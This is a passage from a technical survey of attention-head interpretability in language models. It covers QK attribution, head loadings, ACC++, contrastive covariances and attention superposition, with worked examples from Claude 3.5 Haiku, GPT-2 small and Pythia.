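Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) give a more general test in *Whose Effect Is It?*. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of patching the whole state. If patching the whole shifts the answer by 1 and patching one part shifts it by 3, patching the rest must shift it by −2. So when patching a part has a larger effect than patching the whole, the rest of the state has an opposing effect, and the part does not necessarily carry the information more purely.

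They found that training a direction to make the new answer as likely as possible tends to select such parts. When they instead trained it to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared.

By this standard, the result for the trained direction in the residual stream is somewhat inflated, since its 140.7% exceeds the 123.6% for the whole stream. The direction that shifts the name movers' attention meets the standard, as does the inhibition signal that Merullo and colleagues patched, which reached 97.5% on similar prompts. They found that signal from the weights, without training on the answer.

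Tanyel and Ayvaz traced most of the excess to attention. They patched a trained direction and froze every later attention map, which removed the part of the effect that came from later heads changing where they attended. Patching a trained direction can raise attention to a position even when patching the whole state there leaves attention unchanged. An experiment can therefore redirect attention in a way the model doesn't on its own. Researchers can detect this by repeating the patch with the whole state and comparing the later attention maps.

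## Finding out why a later head attends where it does

An intervention can show that an earlier head changes where a later head attends, but not what information causes the change. To identify that information, researchers split a single attention score into parts they can name, then trace each part back to whatever produced it.

### What frozen attention maps leave out

The parts are usually features, directions in a model's activations that each stand for a recognisable property, such as being a first name. Researchers find them with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a large set of directions and rebuilds each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. They can draw an attribution graph for a prompt. Its nodes are the features active at each position, and its edges measure how much each feature contributes to later features and to the answer.

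Anthropic's first attribution graphs froze the attention maps at the values they took on the prompt. This makes one feature's effect on another linear and easy to calculate, but the graph can't show why a head attended where it did. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph had a strong edge from "Sally" features at the first "Sally" directly to the output, which shows that the model answered "Sally" because it attended to the first "Sally", but not why it attended there. DecompX and ALTI have the same limitation.

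*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes two calculations. QK attribution explains a head's attention score, and head loadings identify the heads that carried a feature from one position to another.

### Splitting a score into feature pairs

Suppose a sparse autoencoder has rebuilt the residual stream at position $i$ as

$$x_i = \sum_a f_a(i)\,u_a + c + \varepsilon_i$$

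where $u_a$ is the direction of feature $a$, $f_a(i)$ is its strength at this position, $c$ is a constant and $\varepsilon_i$ is the error that the features fail to explain. Substituting this sum for both vectors in the attention score gives

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\sum_{a,b} f_a(i)\, f_b(j)\; u_a W_{QK}\, u_b^{\top} \;+\; \text{terms with constants and errors}$$

Each term in the sum pairs one feature at the query position with one at the key position. The terms add up exactly to the score, so a researcher can sort them by size to find the largest.

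Take a head at the second "Aunt" that scores the position of "Sally". Suppose the relevant strengths and matches, after scaling, are:

| Query feature | Key feature | Strengths | Match | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Aunt" | "name of an aunt" | 2 × 3 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| "Aunt" | "first name" | 2 × 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| "sadness" | "name of an aunt" | 1 × 3 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| "sadness" | "first name" | 1 × 1 | 0 | 0 |

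If "Sally" scores 5.5 and the only other position scores 3, "Sally" gets a weight of 0.92. Removing "name of an aunt" from the key lowers its score to 1 and its weight to 0.12.

This feature is also the part of the score that depends on earlier attention. Nothing in the word "Sally" shows that she is an aunt, so an earlier head must have moved that information from the previous word. QK attribution therefore separates what a position's own token contributes to a score from what earlier heads moved there, which a composition score cannot do for a particular text.

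Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes the induction head as matching a query feature for the token X with a key feature for "the previous token was X". The head may also match a query feature for "the previous token was Y" with a key feature for "Y was two tokens back". That would fit Redwood's test of idealised induction heads, where matching on two preceding tokens also helped.

### Tracing which heads moved a feature

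QK attribution gives reasons for every head's attention, including heads that contribute nothing to the answer. Head loadings pick out the heads that matter. For an edge from feature $a$ at position $j$ to feature $b$ at position $i$ in the next layer, the loading of head $h$ is

$$A^h_{ij}\; f_a(j)\, f_b(i)\; u_a W^h_{OV}\, u_b^{\top}$$

The loading is large only if the head attends from $i$ to $j$ and its OV matrix turns the first feature into the second. For the same two features, a head with an attention weight of 0.8 and an OV match of 0.5 has twice the loading of a head with a weight of 0.2 and a match of 1.

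The formula works only if the edge crosses a single attention layer. In the earlier graphs, an edge could span many layers. With 12 heads per layer and the option of skipping attention, each layer offers 13 choices, so there are about 138 billion paths over ten layers. Kamath and colleagues avoid this growth by placing features at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one attention layer and divides among 12 heads.

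To do so, they considered replacing each attention layer with a network of interpretable units, training autoencoders on the output of each attention layer, or training autoencoders on the residual stream after each layer. The first two methods accumulated so much error over the layers that error terms dominated the graphs, so they chose the third. Its drawback is that effects passing through the MLPs are no longer linear, and an explanation may hold only for inputs very close to the original prompt. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* provides graphs made with the first method for Qwen3-1.7B, an open model.

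### Aunt Sally and other cases in Claude 3.5 Haiku

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that carry "Sally" to the final position combine a general rule for attending to any name with a more specific one for attending to names of aunts or uncles. Kamath and colleagues reduced the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only where these heads computed their keys, which left the content the heads could copy unchanged. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally".

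They had to change 3% to 10% of the model's heads to get this result. They suspect that later heads compensate when others stop attending, a form of self-repair. When they froze the attention of the heads they weren't changing, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads.

The "name of an aunt" information reaches "Sally" through a separate set of heads in earlier layers. These heads attend from "Sally" to the first "Aunt" and write that the previous token was "Aunt". The previous-token head in the A B C A example attends by position alone, but QK attribution explains most of the Haiku heads' scores by matches between "first name" features in the query and "title before a name" features in the key. Kamath and colleagues ignored the effect of position, so the Haiku heads may use position too.

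This is another example of K-composition, in which the information at each step has been identified. The intervention supports the second step, in which later heads use the label on "Sally". The evidence for the first step, in which earlier heads supply the label, comes from head loadings, which measure heads' contributions with the attention maps held fixed.

Several independent feature matches can also lead a head to attend to the same position. In a version of the prompt about "Aunt Mary Sue", the model has just read "Aunt Mary" for the second time and predicts "Sue". One match pairs "Mary" in the query with "the token after Mary" in the key, and another pairs "name of an aunt or uncle" in the query with the same feature in the key. Cross-matches, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", contribute little. Explaining the head's attention therefore takes more than a single query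 direction and a single key direction.

Queries can depend on earlier attention in the same way. When prompted in French for the opposite of "petit" (small), Haiku outputs "grand" (large). The heads that turn "small" into "large" respond to "opposite" features in their queries, and the final position can only have got these features by attending to earlier words. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed these features in the queries, the model began to predict "petit" itself and related words such as "faible".

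### Choosing an answer and checking one

Another prompt is a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. Haiku answers B. A small group of heads attends to the tokens of option B because "correct answer" features are active there. The constant term in the query already gives these heads some tendency to attend to correct answers, and features for being about to answer a multiple-choice question strengthen that tendency.

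To check this, Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" features on B's tokens in the keys and added them to A's or C's, which changed the model's answer. Whether 1945 is correct depends on the question, which comes earlier in the text, so the later heads must rely on earlier heads to move information about the question to that option. The graph shows input from features for the end of the war, but error terms hide most of what came from other positions. This analysis couldn't identify which earlier heads moved the information.

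Kamath and colleagues also asked Haiku whether the colour of a banana is yellow. They expected the model to work out the banana's colour first and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence that it does. Instead, certain heads at the colour word attend back to "banana" when the two fit together, and other heads do so when they don't. They call these concordance and discordance heads:

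| Feature pair | Concordance heads' score | Discordance heads' score |
|---|---|---|
| "Yellow" in the query, "banana" in the key | Raises it | Lowers it |
| "Red" in the query, "banana" in the key | Lowers it | Raises it |

The concordance heads turn the content at "banana" into a feature for plausible properties, which leads to "Yes". The discordance heads turn much the same content into a feature for statements that don't fit, which leads to "No". The model's answer depends mainly on which heads attend to "banana", because the content there barely changes.

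When Kamath and colleagues weakened "yellow" and added "red" in the queries of these heads, the concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more to it, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling up the output of even one such head could reverse the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" through concordance heads took a stronger intervention than changing "Yes" to "No" through discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that a statement has to pass several checks to be accepted as correct, so failing one is enough for it to be rejected.

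The banana case shows attention responding to meaning, but it is weak evidence that attention builds on earlier attention, since the colour word and "banana" could each supply their own features. The evidence is stronger when the same heads check sums. When the model is asked whether 18 + 5 = 23, a feature at "23" for numbers that are five apart matches "5" in the keys. The token "23" can't indicate a gap of five by itself, so an earlier head must have brought information about 18, and that information then helped determine where the concordance heads attended.

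### A head that attends to the word "a"

Using HeadVis, the tool with which they studied induction by rhyme, Luger and colleagues found the clearest case of a later head depending on an earlier head's attention. While examining a middle-layer head of Claude 3.5 Haiku, they came across a passage about a trip to Zambia that also mentions Ivory Coast. At "Ivory", the head put a weight of 0.87 on the "a" in "we've had a real laugh". This looks like an error from the attention map alone.

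Luger and colleagues traced the weight in three steps:

1. QK attribution showed that the largest contribution to the score paired an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" with a Zambian feature at "a".
2. The only earlier word connected with Zambia was "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity. They searched for heads that attended from "a" to this word and found one in an earlier layer.
3. They examined that head's OV matrix. It writes the same Zambian features that the later head reads in its keys.

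This is K-composition. The earlier head's attention put information about Zambia at "a", and the later head attended to "a" because of it.

They then replaced Ivory Coast with other places and measured the later head's attention to "a":

| Place in the query | Attention to "a" |
|---|---|
| Ivory Coast | 0.87 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |
| Lusaka, the capital of Zambia | 0.10 |
| 51 other African countries (median) | 0.27 |

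The head evidently attends less when the place in the query matches the country at "a". However, most of the fall from 0.87 to 0.08 isn't specific to Zambia, because the median for other countries is only 0.27. Zambia's own effect is closer to the fall from 0.27 to 0.08, and something else about Ivory Coast makes its attention unusually high.

Changing the country changes the later head's query, so this experiment doesn't test the earlier head directly. The evidence for the earlier head's role is where it attends and the match between what it writes and what the later head reads. Path patching from the earlier head to the later head's keys would test the connection.

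Luger and colleagues call the later head's behaviour same-set suppression and tested it on sentences with a simpler structure. They wrote 185 sentences that list five cities as being in the same country, although one is foreign. At the country's name, the head attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four in 98% of the sentences, compared with about 20% expected by chance. In other sentences they wrote, the head attended from "Madrid" to Messi rather than to Modrić, who did play for Real Madrid, and from "Europe" to Zambia, the only country in the list outside Europe.

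The head does this through its query and key matrices. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities have somewhat similar vectors, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.) After the matrices transform the vectors, the average is −0.47 for countries and their own cities, and 0.01 for countries and cities elsewhere. The head therefore lowers the scores of matching cities and leaves the others nearly unchanged, so the softmax gives the foreign city more weight.

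The pattern is less clear on ordinary text. The head is active on some passages that have nothing to do with places, and on others that contain only places from one region. Luger and colleagues think they have found only part of what this head does with places. The Zambia passage also differs slightly from the test sentences, because its odd one out is in the query instead of among the keys.

### Finding signals from the QK matrix

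Sparse autoencoders are expensive to train and leave errors. An alternative is to take the parts of a score from the head's own weights. As in the formula for the composition score, a QK matrix breaks down into perpendicular directions on each side, here $p_k$ for queries and $r_k$ for keys, with strengths $\sigma_k$. These directions are its singular vectors, and they split a score into at most $d_h$ terms:

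$$x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top} = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_i \cdot p_k)(r_k \cdot x_j)$$

A term is large only if the query vector contains $p_k$ and the key vector contains $r_k$. Merullo and colleagues used a similar decomposition to find connections between heads, and *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) applied the approach to trace signals in GPT-2's name task.

There is no obvious reason for these directions to match anything the model represents. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) prove in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* that they should match features in a simple case. If a head learns to attend exactly when one feature is in the query and another is in the key, and features are spread evenly over all directions, then training produces a QK matrix whose one pair of singular vectors points exactly along those two features. In small trained models, the alignment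 also held for 20 pairs of features at once, because the features important to the head became nearly perpendicular to one another.

A language model's true features can't be observed, so the idea that singular vectors align with them was tested indirectly. If it is right, a few terms should account for most of a head's attention to one position over others. In Pythia-160M's heads for the name task, one to four terms were typically enough. Randomly rotating the singular vectors while keeping the same singular values removed this concentration. The largest contributions also often came from directions with small singular values, which fits what Merullo and colleagues found in inhibition heads.

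This is good evidence that the directions aren't arbitrary, but perpendicular directions can separate only a limited number of features. A head of width 64 has only 64 pairs, so if it responds to more features than that, some must share a direction. It is still unclear how real heads handle this.

### Attention-causal communication

*Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) turns the decomposition into a circuit-tracing method called ACC. For a head that attends to a certain position, ACC looks for the smallest set of earlier components, and the fewest directions, such that the head would not have attended there if those components hadn't written in those directions. It needs one run of the model and no comparison prompts.

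The softmax makes this search difficult because the weight on one position depends on the scores of all the others. The poster *Why do attention heads attend where they do?* explains that ACC replaces the softmax with relative attention, which is a position's score minus the average score of the other positions. Relative attention is linear, so it can be divided among components, but it can credit components that hardly affect the weight. Suppose three positions score 2, 2 and −2. The first has a relative attention of 2 and a weight of 0.495. If a component lowers the third score to −10, the first position's relative attention rises to 6, but its weight rises only to 0.500.

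Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, removed this approximation in ACC++. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a head and a pair of positions with a high attention weight.
2. Split the vector at the query position into the outputs of all earlier components.
3. Split each output along the head's singular vectors. Each combination of component and direction is a candidate signal.
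4. Rank the candidates by their effect on the actual softmax weight, and remove them from the top until the weight falls below a threshold.

The same steps work for the keys. ACC++ then repeats the search for each attention head that supplied a signal, which builds up a circuit for the prompt. On the name task, the circuits were much smaller than ACC's:

| Model | Components: ACC / ACC++ | Signals: ACC / ACC++ | Signals with a passable description |
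|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 / 85 | 639 / 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 123 / 76 | 354 / 147 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 / 87 | 7,086 / 215 | 31% |

For the last column, a language model described each signal based on texts where it was strong. A description passed if a second model accepted it more often for those texts than for random ones, by more than chance would explain. This test is easy to pass, yet the descriptions of most signals in the largest model failed it. Removing a signal shows only that it caused the attention, and that attention may not affect the answer. In the name task, however, removing subsets of signals often affected the model's performance as well.

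ACC++ gives a more detailed account of name mover 9.9 in GPT-2 small. In the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the correct name, Kelly, comes second. Four heads write a signal at "Kelly" that the automatic description says marks the second item in a parallel pair, and inhibition head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the final "to". When the correct name comes first, head 9.9 receives more general signals about parallel structure. The combined signals in its queries point in roughly opposite directions for the two name orders, which fits the results of Merullo and colleagues' interventions on the same head.

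GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two groups according to the order of the names, while Pythia's differed more with the wording of the prompt. A model trained on several languages reused many of the same components for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, but some of the signals between those components were specific to one language. So two circuits can contain the same heads and still redirect attention in response to different signals.

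ACC++ doesn't trace what caused an MLP to write a signal. If an earlier head brought in the information and an MLP then transformed it, the trace stops at the MLP and misses the dependence on earlier attention. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) split weight matrices into components that they tie to features, so their method can connect MLPs as well as heads. On the name task, it also found components of a duplicate-token head and an induction head that feed inhibition head 8.6.

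### Comparing matches with mismatches

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start from a property the researcher has chosen. They collect queries together with keys that match them in this property and keys that don't, keep everything else as similar as possible, and subtract the average products:

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q^{\top}k \mid \text{match}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q^{\top}k \mid \text{no match}\big]$$

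Suppose a head represents colour and shape as two numbers, each 1 or −1. The product of the two colour numbers is 1 when the colours match and −1 when they don't. The product of the shape numbers averages 0 in both groups, and so do the products of colour and shape, so the only nonzero entry of $\Delta C$ is the colour entry, which is 2. The singular vectors of $\Delta C$ then give the directions in the queries and keys that compare colours.

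Lee and colleagues first trained single heads on artificial data with two known properties. The method recovered how many dimensions each property used, as long as the head had enough dimensions to represent both separately. Otherwise, the properties shared dimensions and the estimates became unreliable.

Some heads in Llama 3.1-8B pick out the members of a category from a list, such as the fruits in a list of mixed items. Five categories, with one direction each, defined a five-dimensional space. Exchanging two keys' coordinates in this space moved attention from items in the requested category to items in another, much more than exchanging their coordinates in a random five-dimensional space did. Some attention stayed on the original items, so the heads also respond to something outside this space.

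A second experiment used prompts that described nine objects in lettered boxes and asked which box held a particular object. The heads found the right box using both the object's place in the list, represented in two or three dimensions, and its identity, represented in nine or ten. Swapping either set of coordinates moved some of the attention to another box, and swapping both moved most of it.

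The box experiment is also relevant to redirection. If the jam is in box Z in the text, the letter Z by itself has no connection with jam or second place in a list. Earlier heads must have moved that information to the letter, and where later heads attend depends on it. Lee and colleagues located the information but didn't trace the heads that moved it.

The method needs no trained features, but it finds only directions the researcher thought to look for. Subtracting the contributions of these known directions from each position's attention score still shows how much of the score remains unexplained.

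### Competition, errors and rotated positions

All these methods explain scores more easily than attention weights. Suppose a feature pair adds 3 to the score of every position. It will rank near the top for any position a researcher examines, but it has no effect on the attention map, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. A head might also attend to one kind of token when it is present and to another kind otherwise. Luger and colleagues note that they would miss such a rule because they examine one pair of positions at a time. Kamath and colleagues can compare attributions across positions, but only by hand. ACC++ handles competition between positions best because it recalculates the softmax after each removal.

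Autoencoder errors affect an attention score twice, because they enter both the query and the key. They also accumulate as a researcher traces a chain of heads backwards, so the earliest steps in the chain are the least certain, as the multiple-choice case showed. Those steps matter most for deciding whether attention builds on earlier attention.

Rotated queries and keys complicate these methods, as they do composition scores. ACC++ moves the rotation from the matrix into the vectors, which restores a single QK matrix for each head. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) instead split the query and key matrices of a small four-layer model into simple parts and calculated how strongly each pair of parts interacts at each distance between tokens. One pair interacted strongly only at short distances, and removing its contribution destroyed attention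 to recent tokens. Kamath and colleagues' account of "Aunt Sally" has no term for distance, so it doesn't explain how the model would choose the latest of several aunts.

### From one prompt to a rule

An attribution is calculated for one prompt, so a general rule inferred from it can be wrong. Luger and colleagues studied a head that helps to read years, among other functions. Haiku splits 1776 into the tokens "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second to the first. In each example they examined, QK attribution paired a feature for "1" with a feature for the particular three digits, which suggested that the head attends this way for every year from 1000 to 1999. When they changed the year and kept the rest of the sentence the same, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

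## When a single head is the wrong unit

The Claude 3.5 Haiku head that reads years also does two unrelated things. Luger and colleagues first knew it as a head that helps measure the width of a line of text by attending from each line break to an earlier one. It also connects the pieces of long words, for example by attending from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

How much the head depends on earlier heads varies with the task. To measure a line, it needs the output of character-counting heads in the previous layer, but in the year examples the matching features came from the tokens "1" and "776" themselves. The claim "head X uses head Y" can therefore be true for one of X's tasks and false for another. The claim can also be misleading when Y does only part of a task that several heads share, possibly in different layers.

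### Heads with several jobs

To check whether the three jobs were distinct inside the head, Luger and colleagues collected the pairs of positions where its output was largest. They plotted the queries, keys and outputs for these pairs along the few directions in which they varied most. The jobs formed separate clusters in all three plots. This makes the researchers fairly confident that the jobs are distinct, but a difference that shows up in such a plot may not affect the attention score. A more direct test would be to build three heads that each do one job and check whether together they reproduce the original, but nobody has done this yet for this head.

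Heads like this seem common. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, inspected the ten features most closely tied to each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, so the researchers estimate that about 90% of the heads do at least two different tasks. The estimate relies on human judgement, and features can look unrelated because nobody has spotted what they share.

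Tests that removed individual heads confirmed one case without using features. Head 10.2 seemed both to copy digits, as in "Image 2/8 ... Image 5/8", and to predict the random-looking characters at the end of a web address. On test prompts for each task, removing this head raised the loss more than removing any other head in its layer.

*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports a similar mixture in a larger model, Mistral-7B. It sorted the attention of all 1,024 heads by type of operation, using passages from novels and leaving out attention sinks. The median head's most common operation accounted for less than a quarter of its attention. That share depends on how finely the operations are divided, but it is low enough to cast doubt on describing a typical head with one word.

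### Why a head can keep its jobs apart

A single neuron in an MLP can't perform several functions on its own. It computes one number $a$ and adds $a\,w$ to the residual stream, where $w$ is a fixed direction. If it responds equally to years and line breaks, it adds the same vector for later layers to read in both cases.

A second neuron that responds to line breaks and names would resolve the ambiguity. The two neurons' values would be (1, 0) for a year, (1, 1) for a line break and (0, 1) for a name, so later layers could tell all three apart even though no property has a neuron to itself. This is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by using combinations of neurons.

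A head's output, $\sum_j A_{ij}\,x_j W_{OV}$, can point in as many as $d_h$ independent directions. If the OV matrix turns the token "1" into (1, 0) and a line break into (0, 1), a later head that reads only the first coordinate responds to years and ignores line breaks, without needing input from any other head. The first head's jobs needn't compete for attention, because a different kind of token triggers each one.

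Luger and colleagues conclude that a head can have several jobs with or without superposition, and they don't know which is true of the head in Haiku. If there is no superposition, researchers could in principle separate the jobs by splitting up the head's own matrices, much as Merullo and colleagues did with the inhibition heads. If there is superposition, they would have to analyse several heads together.

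### One general job that looks like several

The head that selects the answer in multiple-choice questions may be an example of the opposite mistake. The ordinary text it responds to most strongly includes no multiple-choice questions. One example is a function that classifies sentiment, and another is a dialogue between two speakers. The head's queries, keys and outputs form one continuous cloud instead of separate clusters, even though these jobs look unrelated.

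In each example that Luger and colleagues analysed, the head attends from a position where the model is about to produce some content to a position where features mark that content as relevant, and then copies it. But QK attribution finds different features in each example. The query feature for answering a multiple-choice question never occurs together with the key feature for sentiment.

They therefore tested whether the head itself distinguishes these features. They multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key weights and looked for other features that gave a similar result. The closest were other markers of relevant content, which are nearly perpendicular to one another in the residual stream. A matrix can map perpendicular vectors to the same output. For example, one that adds two numbers gives 1 for both (1, 0) and (0, 1). The same test on the year-reading head returned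 only features about years.

Their best guess is that the answer-selection head has one general job, but they aren't fully convinced. They looked at only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to check against the rest. If the guess is right, the head attends to whatever earlier layers have marked as relevant, which is unusually close to what people mean when they say that attention builds on earlier judgements of salience.

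### How heads could share a job

Suppose a text contains the token A, and the model should then predict C after a later B, E after a later D, and F after a later G. One head can't do all of this by attending to A, because it copies the same information from A whatever the current token is. The current token affects only how much of that information the head copies.

Two heads can follow all three rules. Let the first head's output from A add 4 to the score of C and 3 to the score of F, and let the second head's add 4 to E and 3 to F:

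| Current token | Heads attending to A | Score of C | Score of E | Score of F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | First | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| D | Second | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| G | Both | 4 | 4 | 6 |

The model predicts F only when both heads attend to A. Someone who studied the heads separately would label them "predicts C" and "predicts E" and miss the rule for F.

Researchers call this attention superposition, by analogy with superposition in neurons. Some use the term for any job spread over several heads, but Bushnaq and colleagues reserve it for cases like this one, where a layer spreads several jobs over a smaller number of heads. *An OV Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* explains that Anthropic's first toy model used rules of this kind because they push a model with too few heads to combine the heads it has. Luger and colleagues say it isn't clear that such toy models capture anything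 that happens in real heads.

### Three replacements for heads

Three methods replace attention heads with a much larger set of units, each of which writes in a single direction. Only a few of these units are active at any position.

Attention-output autoencoders are sparse autoencoders trained on the combined output of all the heads in a layer. Wang and colleagues had not identified what the position signal in GPT-2 small's name task represents. Kissane and colleagues used one of these autoencoders to explain it, and three features suggested that the signal records whether the repeated name first came before or after "and".

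They tested this by replacing the outputs of two attention layers at the second "John" with outputs from altered prompts. When the altered prompts had different names and added text in two places, but kept the name on the same side of "and", the replacement preserved 93% of the preference for the right name, relative to setting these outputs to zero. Changing only "and" to "alongside" preserved 43%. The features thus led to a description that was not apparent from any single head's attention map, but they don't explain what determined where the heads attended.

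Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, describe multi-token transcoders, which Anthropic introduced in April 2025. A transcoder finds features at the source position, moves them, and writes the result at the destination. Feature $a$ has its own attention map, which is a weighted sum of the original heads' maps:

$$B^a = \sum_h \ell_{a,h}\,A^h, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_a \Big(\sum_j B^a_{ij}\, f_a(j)\Big)\, w_a$$

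Here $f_a(j)$ is the feature's strength at position $j$, $w_a$ is the direction it writes in, and the loadings $\ell_{a,h}$ determine how much it uses each head. A loading can be negative, and some features subtract attention to the previous token from attention to the current one. Training learns the features and loadings together, so a researcher can see what information is moved and which heads are involved.

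Low-rank sparse attention also learns where to attend. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the 12 heads in each layer of Pythia-160M with about 6,000 units, 64 of them active at a time. Groups of 64 units share query and key weights, but each unit has its own value and output direction.

In Llama 3.1-8B, the method found units that each fetch partial information about a number. For "36 + 62 =", one unit responds when the first number is between 27 and 43, another when its last digit is 4, 5 or 6, and a third when its last digit is 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 satisfies all three conditions.

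| Method | What it learns | What it inherits from the original layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-output autoencoder | The directions that make up the output | The finished output, with no account of where it came from |
| Multi-token transcoder | What to read, what to write and which heads to combine | The attention maps |
| Low-rank sparse attention | Where to attend, what to read and what to write | Only the inputs, and the outputs it must reproduce |

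Learning new queries and keys improves the fit slightly. The units trained by He and colleagues left 11.3% of the variation in the layer's output unexplained, compared with 12.4% when the units had to use the original query and key weights. The fit became much worse when the queries and keys had fewer dimensions than those of the original heads, so the rules for where to attend did not become simpler.

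Jermyn and colleagues had similar trouble when they tried to rebuild attention maps from pairs of simple query and key features. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and adding more features barely improved it.

Limiting each unit to one output direction can also split one job into too many units. An induction head can copy almost any token, but Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of separate features such as "'board' comes next". Luger and colleagues think such behaviours may be better understood as a whole. Jermyn and colleagues looked for a natural size for these units by grouping features that used the same mix of heads, but the groups ranged smoothly from small to large.

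It is also unclear how well these units can show that one layer's attention depends on another's. He et al. failed in early attempts to find units linked by Q- or K-composition, but they did trace an induction circuit in a two-layer model after replacing its MLPs as well.

### Do real models spread jobs over heads?

Jermyn and colleagues compared ordinary multi-token transcoders with a version in which each feature could use only one head. In an 18-layer language model, the restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. Its features were also harder to interpret and more often attended between seemingly unrelated tokens. They regard this as moderate evidence of attention superposition but describe all the results as preliminary.

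Duplicate heads could explain part of the difference. If two induction heads both copy "board", an ordinary transcoder can use one feature with a loading on each head, but the restricted version needs two features. This duplication doesn't hide what the heads do, because either head could be understood by itself.

He and colleagues' results raise the same question. They counted how many original heads were needed to account for 90% of each unit in Pythia-160M. About half the units came mainly from one head, a quarter from two, and the rest from three or more, though in their main text they say about 25% are spread over several heads. One example, a unit that copies "you", is split almost equally between two heads, but each is itself an induction head.

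Heads that seem to perform the same function may also have specialised. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5, and Kissane and colleagues found that head 5.1 mostly activates only when two tokens in a row match, whereas head 5.5 needs only one match. When they changed the earlier of two matching tokens in real text, head 5.1's attention to the expected token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, but head 5.5's remained at 0.43.

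In a second experiment, Jermyn and colleagues studied jobs spread across layers. They chose layers 4 and 10, which have clear induction heads, and trained one sparse autoencoder on the value vectors of each layer and another on both together. At the same error, the joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features as the two separate ones combined. They consider this significant evidence that attention uses representations that span layers.

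I find this less convincing as evidence of shared jobs. Both layers read the same residual stream, so a feature present at layer 4 may still be there at layer 10. If 20 features were active in both layers, separate dictionaries would count them as 40 and a joint dictionary as 20, even if the heads in the two layers did unrelated things with them. Value vectors also don't depend on where their own layer attends, so they show only what the heads could have moved.

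In May 2026, Luger and colleagues wrote that they suspected attention superposition but had "no confirmed example in a real LLM". This doesn't contradict the earlier results, which were averages over many features. Luger and colleagues are looking for a specific behaviour that is hard to understand from any one head but clear from a few heads together. The heads that work out where to break lines don't qualify, because each can be understood by itself.

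The closest candidate for a mechanism shared across heads in a trained language model comes from Bushnaq and colleagues' work on a small four-layer model, first released in April 2026. The model's attention to recent tokens relies on a pair of query and key parts that operates in most second-layer heads, and removing the query part affected all the heads that had relied on it. The head that attends most to the previous token gives that token only about 60% of its attention, and the same query part also helps the head attend to punctuation further back.

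This is good evidence that a job can be spread across several heads while one head does several jobs. But it doesn't meet Luger and colleagues' standard, since that head is recognisable on its own as a previous-token head. The heads also seem to read mostly different information from the recent tokens, so they may share a rule for where to attend but each move different information. Not every job in the layer is spread so widely. The query part that links verbs such as "is" to an earlier "there" or "it" sits mainly in one head, with a smaller share in a second.

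*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (ICML 2026) provides a clearer case by training transformers on artificial sequences produced by several independent processes, so the correct computation is known in advance. The models keep track of each process in its own subspace of the residual stream, perpendicular to the others. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) found that such subspaces largely overlap before training and separate during it. However, a process need not have its own attention heads, even when it has its own subspace.

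The reason is that the task determines only the heads' total contribution to each subspace. In a simplified case, suppose head $h$ multiplies content in one subspace by $c_h$. The total weight on position $j$ is then

$$\sum_h c_h\, A^h_{ij}$$

Two heads might attend to two positions, the first with weights of (0.9, 0.1) and the second with weights of (0.1, 0.9). If both heads have a multiplier of 0.5 in the first subspace, their total there is (0.5, 0.5). If the first head has a multiplier of 0.75 in the second subspace and the second head has 0.25, their total there is (0.7, 0.3). Both heads contribute to both processes, and neither head's attention map resembles either total. Two specialised heads, one for each subspace, would produce the same result with weights of (0.5, 0.5) and (0.7, 0.3).

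The paper calls its version of this total "effective subspace attention" and uses it to recover the predicted computation when the individual maps look meaningless. Whether heads specialise or share a computation depends on the processes, the number of heads and the course of training. In language models, nobody knows the correct totals beforehand, so an unreadable map could belong to a head that performs several computations, to one of several heads that share a computation, or to a computation that the researcher has divided up wrongly.

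## Whether deeper layers build on earlier attention or only adjust the output

Researchers have traced circuits in which a later attention head depends on an earlier one, but these circuits include a small share of a model's heads, and large models have dozens of layers. The remaining layers may also combine information that earlier heads gathered, or they may only make small adjustments to a nearly finished prediction.

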